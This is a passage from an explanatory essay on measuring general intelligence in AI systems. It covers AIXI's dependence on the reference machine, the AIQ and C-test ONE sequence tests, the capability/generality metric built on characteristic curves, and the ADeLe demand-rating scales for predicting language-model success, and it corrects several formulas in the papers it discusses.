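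Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine. Their constructions use deliberately perverse machines, which they call unnatural, so they don't prove that sensible machines give conflicting results. But "natural" is hard to define. One could accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. But a machine rigged to make AIXI act as a chosen agent would, whenever AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, needs only a seven-bit translator to imitate the standard one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the chosen agent, which takes few bits if the agent is simple. Someone also has to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010 by looking at how easily machines simulate each other, but found that the calculation he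 had hoped would identify the simplest machines has no solution.

This problem doesn't arise in prediction, because a program that predicts the next symbol of a sequence sees the correct answer after each prediction. A bad choice of language therefore causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that avoids an action because its weights make that action look disastrous never finds out what the action would have led to.

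### Tests with sampled environments

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) kept the agents, environments and rewards but redesigned the rest to make a test that someone could run. They wanted it to work for any person, animal or machine, at any speed and any level of intelligence. They call it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any point and get an approximate score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs.

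Uninformative environments waste time in a short test, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments that separate good agents from bad ones, react immediately to what the agent does, and have balanced expected scores. They replace *K* with a computable measure of complexity, and the test adjusts the environments to the agent's level as it runs. Complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's formula, so agent A's advantage in the example is smaller. The paper defines four versions of the test, which differ in whether they have the anytime feature and whether they take the agent's speed into account.

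In the much more modest prototype, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a standard learning program in environments with three, six or nine states. The program used a form of Q-learning that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The connections between states were random, and reward and punishment moved along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the people did no better than the program. They suspect that such simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, the environments left out most of what makes people more versatile than the program, and a tie on this test is weak evidence about breadth.

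The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists follow-up work, including a 2011 proposal for the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", a weighting meant to be more realistic than one based on simplicity alone.

Legg and Joel Veness built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which is unrelated to Pereyda and Holder's measure with the same abbreviation. They avoid computing *K* by generating programs at random. If a coin toss decides every bit, a particular three-bit program turns up one time in eight and a particular ten-bit program one time in 1,024, so short programs are drawn more often, which gives them the right weight. The score is a plain average of the agent's rewards over all the sampled programs. Many different programs can produce the same environment, and all of them count towards its weight.

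For the reference machine, Legg and Veness use BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, and add a ninth that produces random symbols. In each round, the sampled program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discard programs that exceed 1,000 steps in a round. They run every remaining program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

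They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest score to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined forms of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter episodes because it learns slowly, while the order of the others stayed the same. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score.

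Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results when they changed the number of symbols on BF's tape, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed more computing steps. They found this encouraging, especially since BF was the first and only machine they tried, but all these variants are still versions of BF. The agents also belong to a single family of learning programs whose ranking was known in advance, and Legg and Veness didn't check the scores against tasks outside the sample. They found the environments from programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and many from programs of about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them.

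Legg and Veness note that a language built around lists would favour tasks involving lists, and one built around logic would favour logical rules. They suggest that a sufficiently complex machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge had about the probability it has in reality. That would be a much better weighting for most purposes, but somebody would have to decide which challenges occur in reality and how often, and counting bits was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

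They also argue that a very powerful agent would do well on any machine if it could practise on sampled environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's later result doesn't refute this, because their AIXI gets no practice and loses everything with its first action.

### Language models as reference machines

Hernández-Orallo (2026) returns to the problem in *Artificiality's First Exam*, using a language model as the reference machine instead of a minimal language like BF. The programs are prompts in ordinary English, and a prompt's length depends on how probable its words are under the model. A word to which the model assigns a probability of one in eight adds three bits, and a word with a probability of one adds none. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is therefore a short program, because the words are common and information about the countries is already in the model. A BF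 program for the same list would have to spell out every name.

His test, C-test ONE, descends from one he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Test-takers see the beginning of a sequence and must give the next five terms. A language model generates the sequences, and a series of checks removes those with inconsistent answers or with a rival continuation about as simple as the intended one. The reference model must then produce the right continuation when given a suitable hint. An item's complexity is the smallest encoded length of a successful hint, given the terms already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to apply it. With Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the reference model, 51 of 151 sequences passed every check.

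Hernández-Orallo gave these items to twelve language models. Complexity and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, so models usually failed more often on the complex items. A much cruder measure, the improbability of the displayed terms under the reference model, had a correlation of −0.68 with success. The models' overall results had a correlation of 0.76 with a general score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many other benchmarks, although only ten of the twelve models had such a score. This is better evidence than the earlier attempts offered that a test made only of sequences can predict results beyond the test.

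He replies to the old objection about reference machines by saying that a language model makes complexity meaningful to people because it has human language and culture built in. He admits that this mostly means English and Western culture, and suggests using other models for other cultures. He criticises SuperARC, another recent sequence test for language models, for treating cultural knowledge as contamination and falling back on mostly binary strings. When that test asked for the rule behind a sequence, the models mostly gave the equivalent of "print this sequence".

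Even a meaningful machine isn't neutral, as his own figures show. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 could handle items of up to 69 bits before its fitted success rate fell below two-thirds, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 59. When he repeated the analysis with Phi-4, a model of similar size from a different developer, Haiku reached 59 bits and Flash-Lite 71. Part of this reversal may be chance, since the two machines certified different items and Phi-4 certified only 38. Still, the ranking reversed as it did in the three-environment example, here with real systems and two reference machines that were not designed to produce it.

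C-test ONE also drops the sum central to Legg and Hutter's formula. Hernández-Orallo treats an item's complexity in bits as its level of difficulty, rather than as a reason to give it less weight, and looks for the level at which each model begins to fail.

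## Using task difficulty to separate breadth from level

Knowing the level at which a model begins to fail isn't enough to judge its breadth, because the model may also miss many easier items. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two numbers. *Capability* measures how far a system's successes reach along a scale of difficulty. *Generality* measures how close the system comes to solving everything below some level of difficulty and nothing above it. An assistant that can do a wide range of simple things but nothing harder is therefore general without being very capable, while a savant who solves hard problems but fails many easier ones has high capability and low generality.

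They start with two systems that each take six tasks of four items. System A gets 75% on three tasks and 50% on the other three. System B gets 100% on three tasks, 75% on one and 0% on the other two. Both average 62.5%. The variance across tasks is 0.016 for A and 0.203 for B, and A gets at least half the items right on every task, so A looks broader.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this is the wrong conclusion. The tasks differ in difficulty, so a score of 75% on one may be harder to achieve than 75% on another. The variance also depends on how the test designer groups the items. If we treat the 24 items separately, both systems have a variance of 0.234, but grouping them by subject shows that A fails every item in one of the four subjects. B does consistently well on the easy items and much worse on the harder ones, while A fails some items at every level of difficulty, so B is the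 more general system once we take difficulty into account.

### From a curve to two numbers

A system's *characteristic curve* plots its success rate ψ(*h*) against difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

A success rate has no unit, so capability has the same unit as difficulty. If a system correctly multiplies all numbers of up to four digits and none that are longer, its capability is four digits. Like ability, capability doesn't depend on how many easy or hard items a test contains. The two are equal when the success rate falls smoothly and symmetrically as difficulty rises.

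Generality depends on where the area lies. The formula uses the curve's first moment, which counts successes on hard problems more heavily:

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

Dividing *M* by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the problems that the system solves. For a system that solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, this average is half of Ψ, so *M* is Ψ²/2. Any other curve with the same area has more of its successes on hard problems, which makes *M* larger. The *spread* measures the excess:

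*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/*S*, which is infinite for a perfect step. Three systems with a capability of 4, on a scale from 0 to 10, cover the possible extremes:

| What the system solves | Ψ | *M* | *S*² | *S* | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to level 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 40% of the items at every level | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Only levels 6 to 10 | 4 | 32 | 48 | 6.9 | −1 |

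The last column rescales the spread to make tests with different units comparable. On a scale that ends at *q*, a flat curve has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ), here 4 × 6 = 24, and the worst possible curve has twice that. If *R* is a system's squared spread divided by the flat value, its normalised generality is √(1 − *R*) when *R* is at most 1, and −√(*R* − 1) when *R* is larger. The paper prints a single formula for both cases, which needs this correction because it takes the square root of a negative number for any system that does better than flat. The square root makes small departures from flat look large, so a system whose squared spread is only 10% below the flat value scores 0.32.

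The spread is easiest to interpret when the success rate falls with difficulty along a cumulative normal curve, because the spread is then the standard deviation. A system with a capability of 10 and a spread of 2 would solve about 84% of items at level 8 and 16% at level 12. The smaller the spread, the better we can predict individual results. If a system with zero spread solves one item, it also solves every easier one, and of two such systems, the more capable one solves everything the other does.

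### What a high score can hide

A calculator that adds perfectly up to its display limit has a normalised generality of +1 on a test of addition. The formula compares levels of difficulty, so it measures breadth only if the items at each level are varied. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, a set of working notes on the metric, acknowledges that a system can be general inside a test and highly specialised compared with everything outside it. He suggests choosing a difficulty, picking evenly among all solutions of that difficulty, and then building tasks that require those solutions. This is easier for small computer programs than for the work people want AI systems to do.

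A flat curve can also have two different causes. One system may always solve the same 40% of items at each level, because it knows some subjects and not others. Another may have a 40% chance of solving each item. The first is a specialist and the second is unreliable, but both get a normalised generality of 0. In the 2018 notes, Hernández-Orallo separates them by counting an item as solved only if the system's expected success on it exceeds a threshold such as 70%. Under this rule, the specialist still scores 40% and the unreliable system scores zero. Applying the rule requires several attempts at each item. The 2021 paper goes back to average success rates.

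The normalised score also depends on the test's maximum difficulty. Suppose we add items from levels 10 to 20 to the example, and the system that solves only levels 6 to 10 fails all of them. Its capability and spread don't change, but the flat value rises from 24 to 64, and its normalised generality rises from −1 to +0.5 even though it still fails every easy item. A positive score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of difficulties, and scores from two tests are comparable only if both ranges extend equally far beyond what the systems can do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend tests that run from trivial problems to ones that every system fails.

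The argument for insisting on easy problems first assumes that difficulty represents the resources a solution needs. A system with six units of resources can then solve two problems of difficulty 3 or one of difficulty 6. If all problems are equally likely and equally rewarded, solving the easier ones earns more reward. But real problems aren't equally rewarded. A program that can only predict protein structures gets a very low score for generality, yet it may still be the best use of the resources.

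### People, programs, monkeys and rats

In one experiment in the 2021 paper, 496 people each attempted 23 of Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes, where the player looks for a route that collects as many dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depends on features such as its size, dot density and number of steps. The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so more capable people were no more or less consistent than the others. But with 23 mazes per person, a few careless mistakes can change someone's generality a lot, and such noise pulls correlations towards zero.

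Letter series show more clearly that a system can have high capability but low generality. Some items ask for the next letter in a series, such as i after a, c, e, g, and others ask for a letter missing from the middle. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues added results from 12 computer programs to those of 48 people from an earlier study. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions reached capabilities between 11 and 12, which is very good on this test, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series with the kind of pattern they were designed for and failed on simple series with other patterns. MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, was in the middle of the human range on both measures. Among the 48 people, the more capable tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

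For object recognition, the researchers reused data from an experiment where participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The participants were 1,472 people, five macaques and six types of neural network, and the researchers used the amount of distortion as the measure of difficulty. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, and people scored highest on both. This is limited evidence that the two go together, because the data combine all the people into one result and all the macaques into another, leaving only eight points. The range of difficulties was also narrow, and the researchers suspect that this alone could have produced the correlation. The people and the macaques got more than 60% on every problem at the easy end, while each network fell below 60% on at least one of them.

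Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but their own data include an exception. When they reanalysed the comparison between people and Q-learning programs by Insa-Cabrera's team, they found that the programs had about the same capability as the people and higher generality. This result shows only that the programs were more consistent in one family of artificial environments, not that a program with a table of expected rewards is more versatile than a person. The paper also predates today's language models, so its ranking of people and machines is weak evidence about current systems.

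The experiments support the narrower claim that capability and generality are different properties. A capable program can fail many easy items, and the correlation between the two measures varies widely from test to test, so an increase in one can't be taken as an increase in the other.

### Where the difficulty numbers come from

In the June 2021 talk *The Generality of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Hernandez-Orallo (2021) called task difficulty "the Elephant in the Room". Results on the iris data, a standard exercise in machine learning, illustrate why. The data contain four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and a classifier has to name the species. The 2021 paper scored the same answers from 419 classifiers twice, each time with a different measure of difficulty. One measure is the share of a flower's ten closest neighbours in the data that belong to a different species. The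 other is the number of conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

| | Difficulty from neighbours | Difficulty from tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| Average normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of capability with generality | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable classifier | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general classifier | A decision tree with Naive Bayes | A support vector machine |

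Both measures are reasonable, and they disagree about which classifier is best on either score and about whether the capable classifiers are less general.

Two scales that put the items in the same order can still rank systems differently by capability. Suppose system A multiplies everything up to six digits and nothing longer, while B gets everything up to two digits and half of the rest up to nine digits. If difficulty is measured in digits, A leads by 6 to 5.5. If it is measured by the number of single-digit products, which is the square of the number of digits, B leads by 42.5 to 36. A's generality is infinite on both scales, because its curve is a perfect step on any scale that keeps the items in the same order. Real curves are never perfect steps, so their spread also depends on the scale.

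Difficulty is *intrinsic* if it comes from the items themselves or from the resources needed to solve them. The most ambitious intrinsic measure is Levin's Kt, which the letter series used. Each solution's score is the length of its program in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run, and a problem's difficulty is the lowest score of any solution. For example, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, and a 25-bit program that takes 8 steps scores 25 + 3 = 28. If both solve the same problem, its difficulty is at most 28. Legg and Hutter's complex environment that always gives the maximum reward would be easy on this scale, because a short program that takes any action solves it.

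Levin's Kt still needs a reference machine. Changing the machine changes each problem's difficulty by at most a fixed number of bits, a much smaller effect than multiplying a weight by 2¹⁰⁰. But if a whole test covers 12 bits, a change of even five bits in some items matters a great deal. Hernández-Orallo accepts in his notes that two machines can produce very different scores, and his later C-test ONE, where two models swapped places, is an example.

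A poor difficulty measure can also make a system look narrow. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from one they had met before, with up to 72 smells in a session, and the researchers measured difficulty by the number of earlier smells. The rats' average normalised generality was 0.28. That could mean each rat had strange gaps in its memory, or that the number of smells has little to do with how hard the choice is. The 2021 paper leans towards the second explanation. The formula can't distinguish the two, because any mismatch between difficulty and success lowers the generality score.

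### Difficulty from other systems' failures

*Extrinsic* difficulty comes from the results of other systems, such as the share of them that fail an item. This works for almost any test, but it makes the measure depend on which systems are included. Suppose four ordinary systems solve ten everyday items and fail ten exotic ones, and one odd system does the reverse. The everyday items then have a failure rate of 20% and the exotic ones 80%, and the ordinary systems look general. Adding six copies of the odd system changes the rates to 64% and 36%. The everyday items now count as hard, and the ordinary systems look like specialists although they haven't changed. We can avoid this by calculating the difficulties once, from a fixed reference group, and using them for every later system.

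Chess tournaments provide an extrinsic difficulty scale because a program's opponents differ in strength. At the 2005 world championship for chess programs, the winner, Zappa, beat every opponent except the last-place program, with which it drew. Using each opponent's final score as its difficulty, Hernández-Orallo calculated a capability of 10.12 for Zappa, the highest of the 12 programs, and a generality (1/*S*) of 0.28, the third lowest. The low generality score correctly reflects Zappa's lapse against the easiest opponent, but that lapse was only one game.

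The researchers also used extrinsic difficulty for collections of video games and for tests of apes. In one version, they turned each game into a series of pass marks, such as beating the weakest system, the second weakest and so on, and used each pass mark's rank as its difficulty. They reported an average normalised generality of 0.83 for 45 Atari games and 0.74 for five tests of physical reasoning in orangutans. These averages are weak evidence of breadth. A system that reaches a high pass mark in a game automatically reaches all the lower ones, so its curve can only go down. If a system's rank in every game were random, its curve would fall in a straight line from 1 to 0. Its squared spread would be a third of the flat value, and its normalised generality would be √(2/3), or about 0.82. A system that is excellent at some games and hopeless at others can therefore score as high as the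 Atari average.

The evidence has a serious gap. The experiments with intrinsic difficulty each used only one kind of problem, such as mazes, letters, pictures, smells or flowers, so they measured how evenly a system copes with one task. The experiments that covered several tasks all derived their difficulties from the results of other systems or animals. To measure breadth in the ordinary sense without that dependence, we need an intrinsic scale that can compare the difficulty of a maze with that of a translation, which neither dots nor digits can provide. Rating every item against a common rubric is one way to try.

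### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI evaluation should be based on generality, the assumption that we want systems which do many things. They argue that evaluation doesn't need two other assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property which explains the results (realism). As evidence, they compare language models on the ARC-AGI puzzles, whose developers present them as tests of general intelligence, with LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models that did better on the puzzles weren't always the ones people preferred, and they didn't reliably do better on tasks such as extracting names from text.

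To show that generality can do without the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity can meet the sports' conflicting demands. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the first engineer also relied on a fixed list of sports, which was the right one. Dhar and colleagues allow the sample of tasks to change over time, which is sensible, but someone still has to choose the sample and its weights at each evaluation.

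They first define generality as a system's average performance across tasks, then explain why an average isn't enough. Two systems with the same average can have different characteristic curves, with one failing only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on believing in intelligence as a hidden property. But it doesn't show that a fixed set of tasks is useless, although they claim this when they write that fixing the tasks removes the difficulty structure. The 23 mazes were a fixed set and had a usable difficulty scale.

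The formula they give for spread is a more serious problem. They attribute the relation between generality and spread to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but define spread differently:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the solved problems. This measures how far the successes lie from their own centre, not how far the curve is from a clean step. For a system that solves everything up to Ψ, the result is Ψ³/12 instead of zero, so it grows as the system improves:

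| What the system solves | *S*² in the 2021 formula | *S*² in the 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to level 4 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Only levels 6 to 10 | 48 | 5.3 |
| 40% of the items at every level | 24 | 33.3 |
| Everything up to level 8 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Everything up to level 10 | 0 | 83.3 |

Generality is again 1/*S*, so a larger *S* means a less general system. Under the 2025 formula, a system that solves the entire test is less general than one that gets 40% at every level, and a system that solves only the hard items is as general as one that solves only the easy items. Dividing by capability would slow the growth of *S*, but systems that solve only easy or only hard items would still tie. Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as a sign that successes are concentrated on easy problems, which is true of the 2021 formula but not of theirs. They don't calculate the measure for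 any model, so no published ranking depends on the mistake, and they could fix it by using the original formula.

Their mathematical case for testing many tasks also needs a correction. They claim that with *n* tasks of *m* items each, the error in estimating a system's average over all tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). Their proof includes a separate term for the error from sampling only *n* tasks, which shrinks as 1/√*n* regardless of *m*, but the final result omits this term. Suppose a model is perfect at half of all tasks and fails completely at the other half, so its true average is 50%. If we test it on four randomly chosen tasks with 10,000 items each, we learn its score on those four almost exactly. But its average over the four could be anything from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and only testing more tasks would reduce that.

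## Rating what each task demands and reading off abilities

We can put a maze and a translation on common scales by asking how much logic and specialist knowledge each one takes, and how closely one has to read. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) turned such questions into a rating system for text items. They call the resulting test ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The work appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in Nature in April 2026. The team includes Hernández-Orallo, whose characteristic curves ADeLe reuses.

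Each item gets a rating on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The last two cover other sources of difficulty. One is how unusual the item is, since a model may have memorised a common question. The other is its volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete it. A 19th rating, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

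Volume has its own scale because test designers often make a test harder just by adding more questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple sums right. If an item contains ten such sums and is marked correct only when all ten are right, the model succeeds about 60% of the time. Each sum is no harder, so only the volume rating should rise.

### One question, from rating to check

One item describes a 68-year-old woman whose breast cancer has spread to her bones. She wants help with back pain so that she can take fewer painkillers, and the test-taker has to choose the best of ten manual techniques for treating her spine. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every item using a separate rubric for each scale, which describes each level and gives three example questions for it. GPT-4o gave this item a 5 on knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine.

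Five members of the research team checked a sample of 50 items for each scale, with three of them rating each item. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating. They also settled on 5 for the back-pain question.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and falls to about 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the human raters and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good, but by the usual formula, two raters who are exactly one level apart on every item of a six-level scale still score 0.83. One-level disagreements may therefore be common, and one level is meant to be a big step. The check would also be stronger if the raters had not belonged to the team that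 designed the rubrics.

GPT-4o also took the test, and it answered the back-pain question correctly despite having given that question the highest rating. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and suggest that either the ratings are wrong or something outside the scales affected the result. Luck is one possibility, since a random guess among ten options has a 10% chance of being right.

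GPT-4o was both a rater and a test-taker, which could distort the results, especially since its successes were the easiest to predict of any model's. But it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3, from a different developer, rated the items. DeepSeek-V3's ratings also predicted the other models' results about as well as GPT-4o's had. Ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did moderately worse, so the method needs a capable rater, though not a particular one.

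### What one level means

For the knowledge scales, the team started from five stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. Using statistics on how many people reach each stage, and allowing for specialisation, they estimated that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They applied the same rule of thumb to the other scales so that a level would mean the same thing on all of them.

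The formal definition bases an item's level on the values of *l* for which at least 95% of groups of 10^*l* people contain someone who answers it correctly. The paper takes the highest such *l*, but larger groups always do at least as well, so the definition works only with the lowest. With that correction, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 3, because only 63% of groups of 100 people contain someone who can answer it, while almost all groups of 1,000 do.

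Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, the type with a true zero, and want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3. The zero makes sense, because a logic puzzle may need no understanding of other people. The claim about doubling is much harder to defend. Going from level 3 to level 6 enlarges the group from a thousand people to a million. That doubles the number of zeros in the group's size, but it doesn't follow that the item demands twice as much reasoning.

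They also offer a statistical interpretation in which doubling the demand halves the *log odds* of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. But they fit *logistic* curves, S-shaped curves whose log odds fall by the same amount with each added level. Suppose a system succeeds 88% of the time at level 2 (log odds of 2) and 50% of the time at level 4 (log odds of 0). Halving the log odds would have given 1 at level 4, a success rate of 73%. The curves are therefore compatible with equal steps between levels, but not with the claimed ratios.

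Nobody has checked the steps on these scales against the success rates of large groups of people, so even their equal size is unconfirmed. Zhou and colleagues leave this calibration to future work. Until someone does it, we can say which of two models does better on a given scale, but a 4.5 in quantitative reasoning may not be a higher level than a 4.3 in logic.

The ratings don't depend on which AI systems take the test, which is an advantage over difficulty ratings based on other systems' failures. But they do depend on people, so if schools taught more statistics, the same statistics question would eventually drop a level.

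### Reading off an ability

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. To calculate this, the team kept only the items on which no other demand was rated higher than natural-science knowledge, which left 3,785 of the battery's 16,108 items. They averaged the model's success at each level and fitted a logistic curve to the averages. The area under the curve gives the ability, so Llama should succeed about half the time at level 4.3, much more often at level 2 and less often at level 5.

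The model got 62% of these items right. Suppose we repeat each of the 699 items at level 5 five hundred times. Almost the entire test then consists of the hardest items, and the model's score falls below 40%. But its average at level 5 is unchanged, and the fit gives every well-filled level the same weight however many items it contains, so the curve stays the same and the ability remains 4.3.

This protects the ability from changes in the number of items at each level, but not from changes in the kind of items. Another medical question in the battery, about a 58-year-old man, is rated 4 on natural sciences and 5 on applied sciences, so it doesn't count towards the natural-science curve. If its applied-science rating had been 4, it would have counted, and a model that failed it for lack of medical knowledge would have received a lower natural-science ability. For the same reason, a model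 weak in mathematics could get a lower natural-science ability from a battery full of physics than from one full of biology. Zhou and colleagues claim in the main paper that abilities are completely independent of other tasks, but acknowledge in the supplement that they depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery.

High abilities are also uncertain because the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so any ability above 5 comes from extending the curve beyond the data. To make the curve come down, the team added an artificial point at level 20 where success is zero, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. By the powers-of-ten rule, a level-20 question would require a group of 10²⁰ people, roughly a billion times as many as have ever lived. Without harder items, the fit needs some assumption like this, but a different one could change the estimated abilities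 of the strongest models.

Repeating the procedure on every scale gives an *ability profile* of 18 numbers. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, as one would expect. They were also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though the result for modelling other minds is tentative because only about 300 items in the battery test it. Still, the profiles show that a change in training can raise some abilities a lot and others hardly at all, which a single average would hide.

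### Comparing abilities with demands

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how to use a profile with a small example in the 2025 preprint. A system has four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item has four demands, (0, 4, 1, 0):

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

Comparing each ability with the matching demand predicts failure, because the second ability is two levels too low. Comparing averages would have suggested success, since the abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25. Raising the second ability to 5 would change the prediction to success, but raising the third to 6 would not.

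This reasoning assumes that a strength can't make up for a weakness, but the supplement has a formula that allows it to. The formula turns each difference into a chance of success with a standard logistic curve, which gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and then combines the chances using an average. If we use the lowest chance, the overall chance of success is 12%. If we use the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) and leave aside the formula's extra term for guessing, it is 52%. Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of average on real results, and the one that best separated successes from failures allows slightly more compensation than the geometric mean. A clear shortfall on one scale is therefore a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't guarantee failure.

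The method helps explain results that look inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, gets 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that the model is excellent at mathematical reasoning or that it is very poor. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2, well above the 2, 1 and 0 that a typical GSM8K item demands on the same scales. OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 and sometimes 5.

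### What existing benchmarks measure

The battery's items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them from papers at 2024 conferences. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark measures what its designers say it does. On the scales it claims to test, a benchmark needed an average rating of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that it includes a good range of levels. On every other scale, the average had to be below 2. No benchmark met both requirements.

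Questions in a Civil Service Examination described as a test of logical reasoning varied most in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they demanded. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly required models to find the right details in the text. Six of the 20 benchmarks didn't have enough range on any scale. So we can't measure breadth by counting benchmark titles and assuming that each one adds a different ability.

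The second requirement is probably too strict, because an extra demand does no harm if every model can easily meet it. A mathematics test that needs level-2 reading is still a good test of mathematics for models that read at level 5, but a bad one for a model that reads at level 2. Whether a benchmark is specific therefore depends partly on which models are tested, and a fixed threshold can't account for that.

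### Predicting results on unseen tasks

The rating system is useful only if it can predict results on new items. For each of the 15 models, the team trained a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether the model would succeed. They tested these programs first on new items from familiar tasks, then on entire tasks left out of training, and finally on entire benchmarks left out of training.

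The reported statistic, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. If the predictor gave 90% and 60% to two items the model solved, and 70% and 20% to two it failed, the solved item has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction also gives 0.5, because it assigns the same probability to every item.

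The supplement also tests smaller sets of ratings. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| What the random forest uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the 19 ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One overall difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only unusualness, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

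The 19 ratings did well against predictors that work directly from the text. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question matched them on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but dropped to 0.79 on unseen ones. A predictor based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, scored 0.74 on those unseen tasks. On unseen benchmarks, both predictors' scores fell much more than the ratings' did. The random forest's probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

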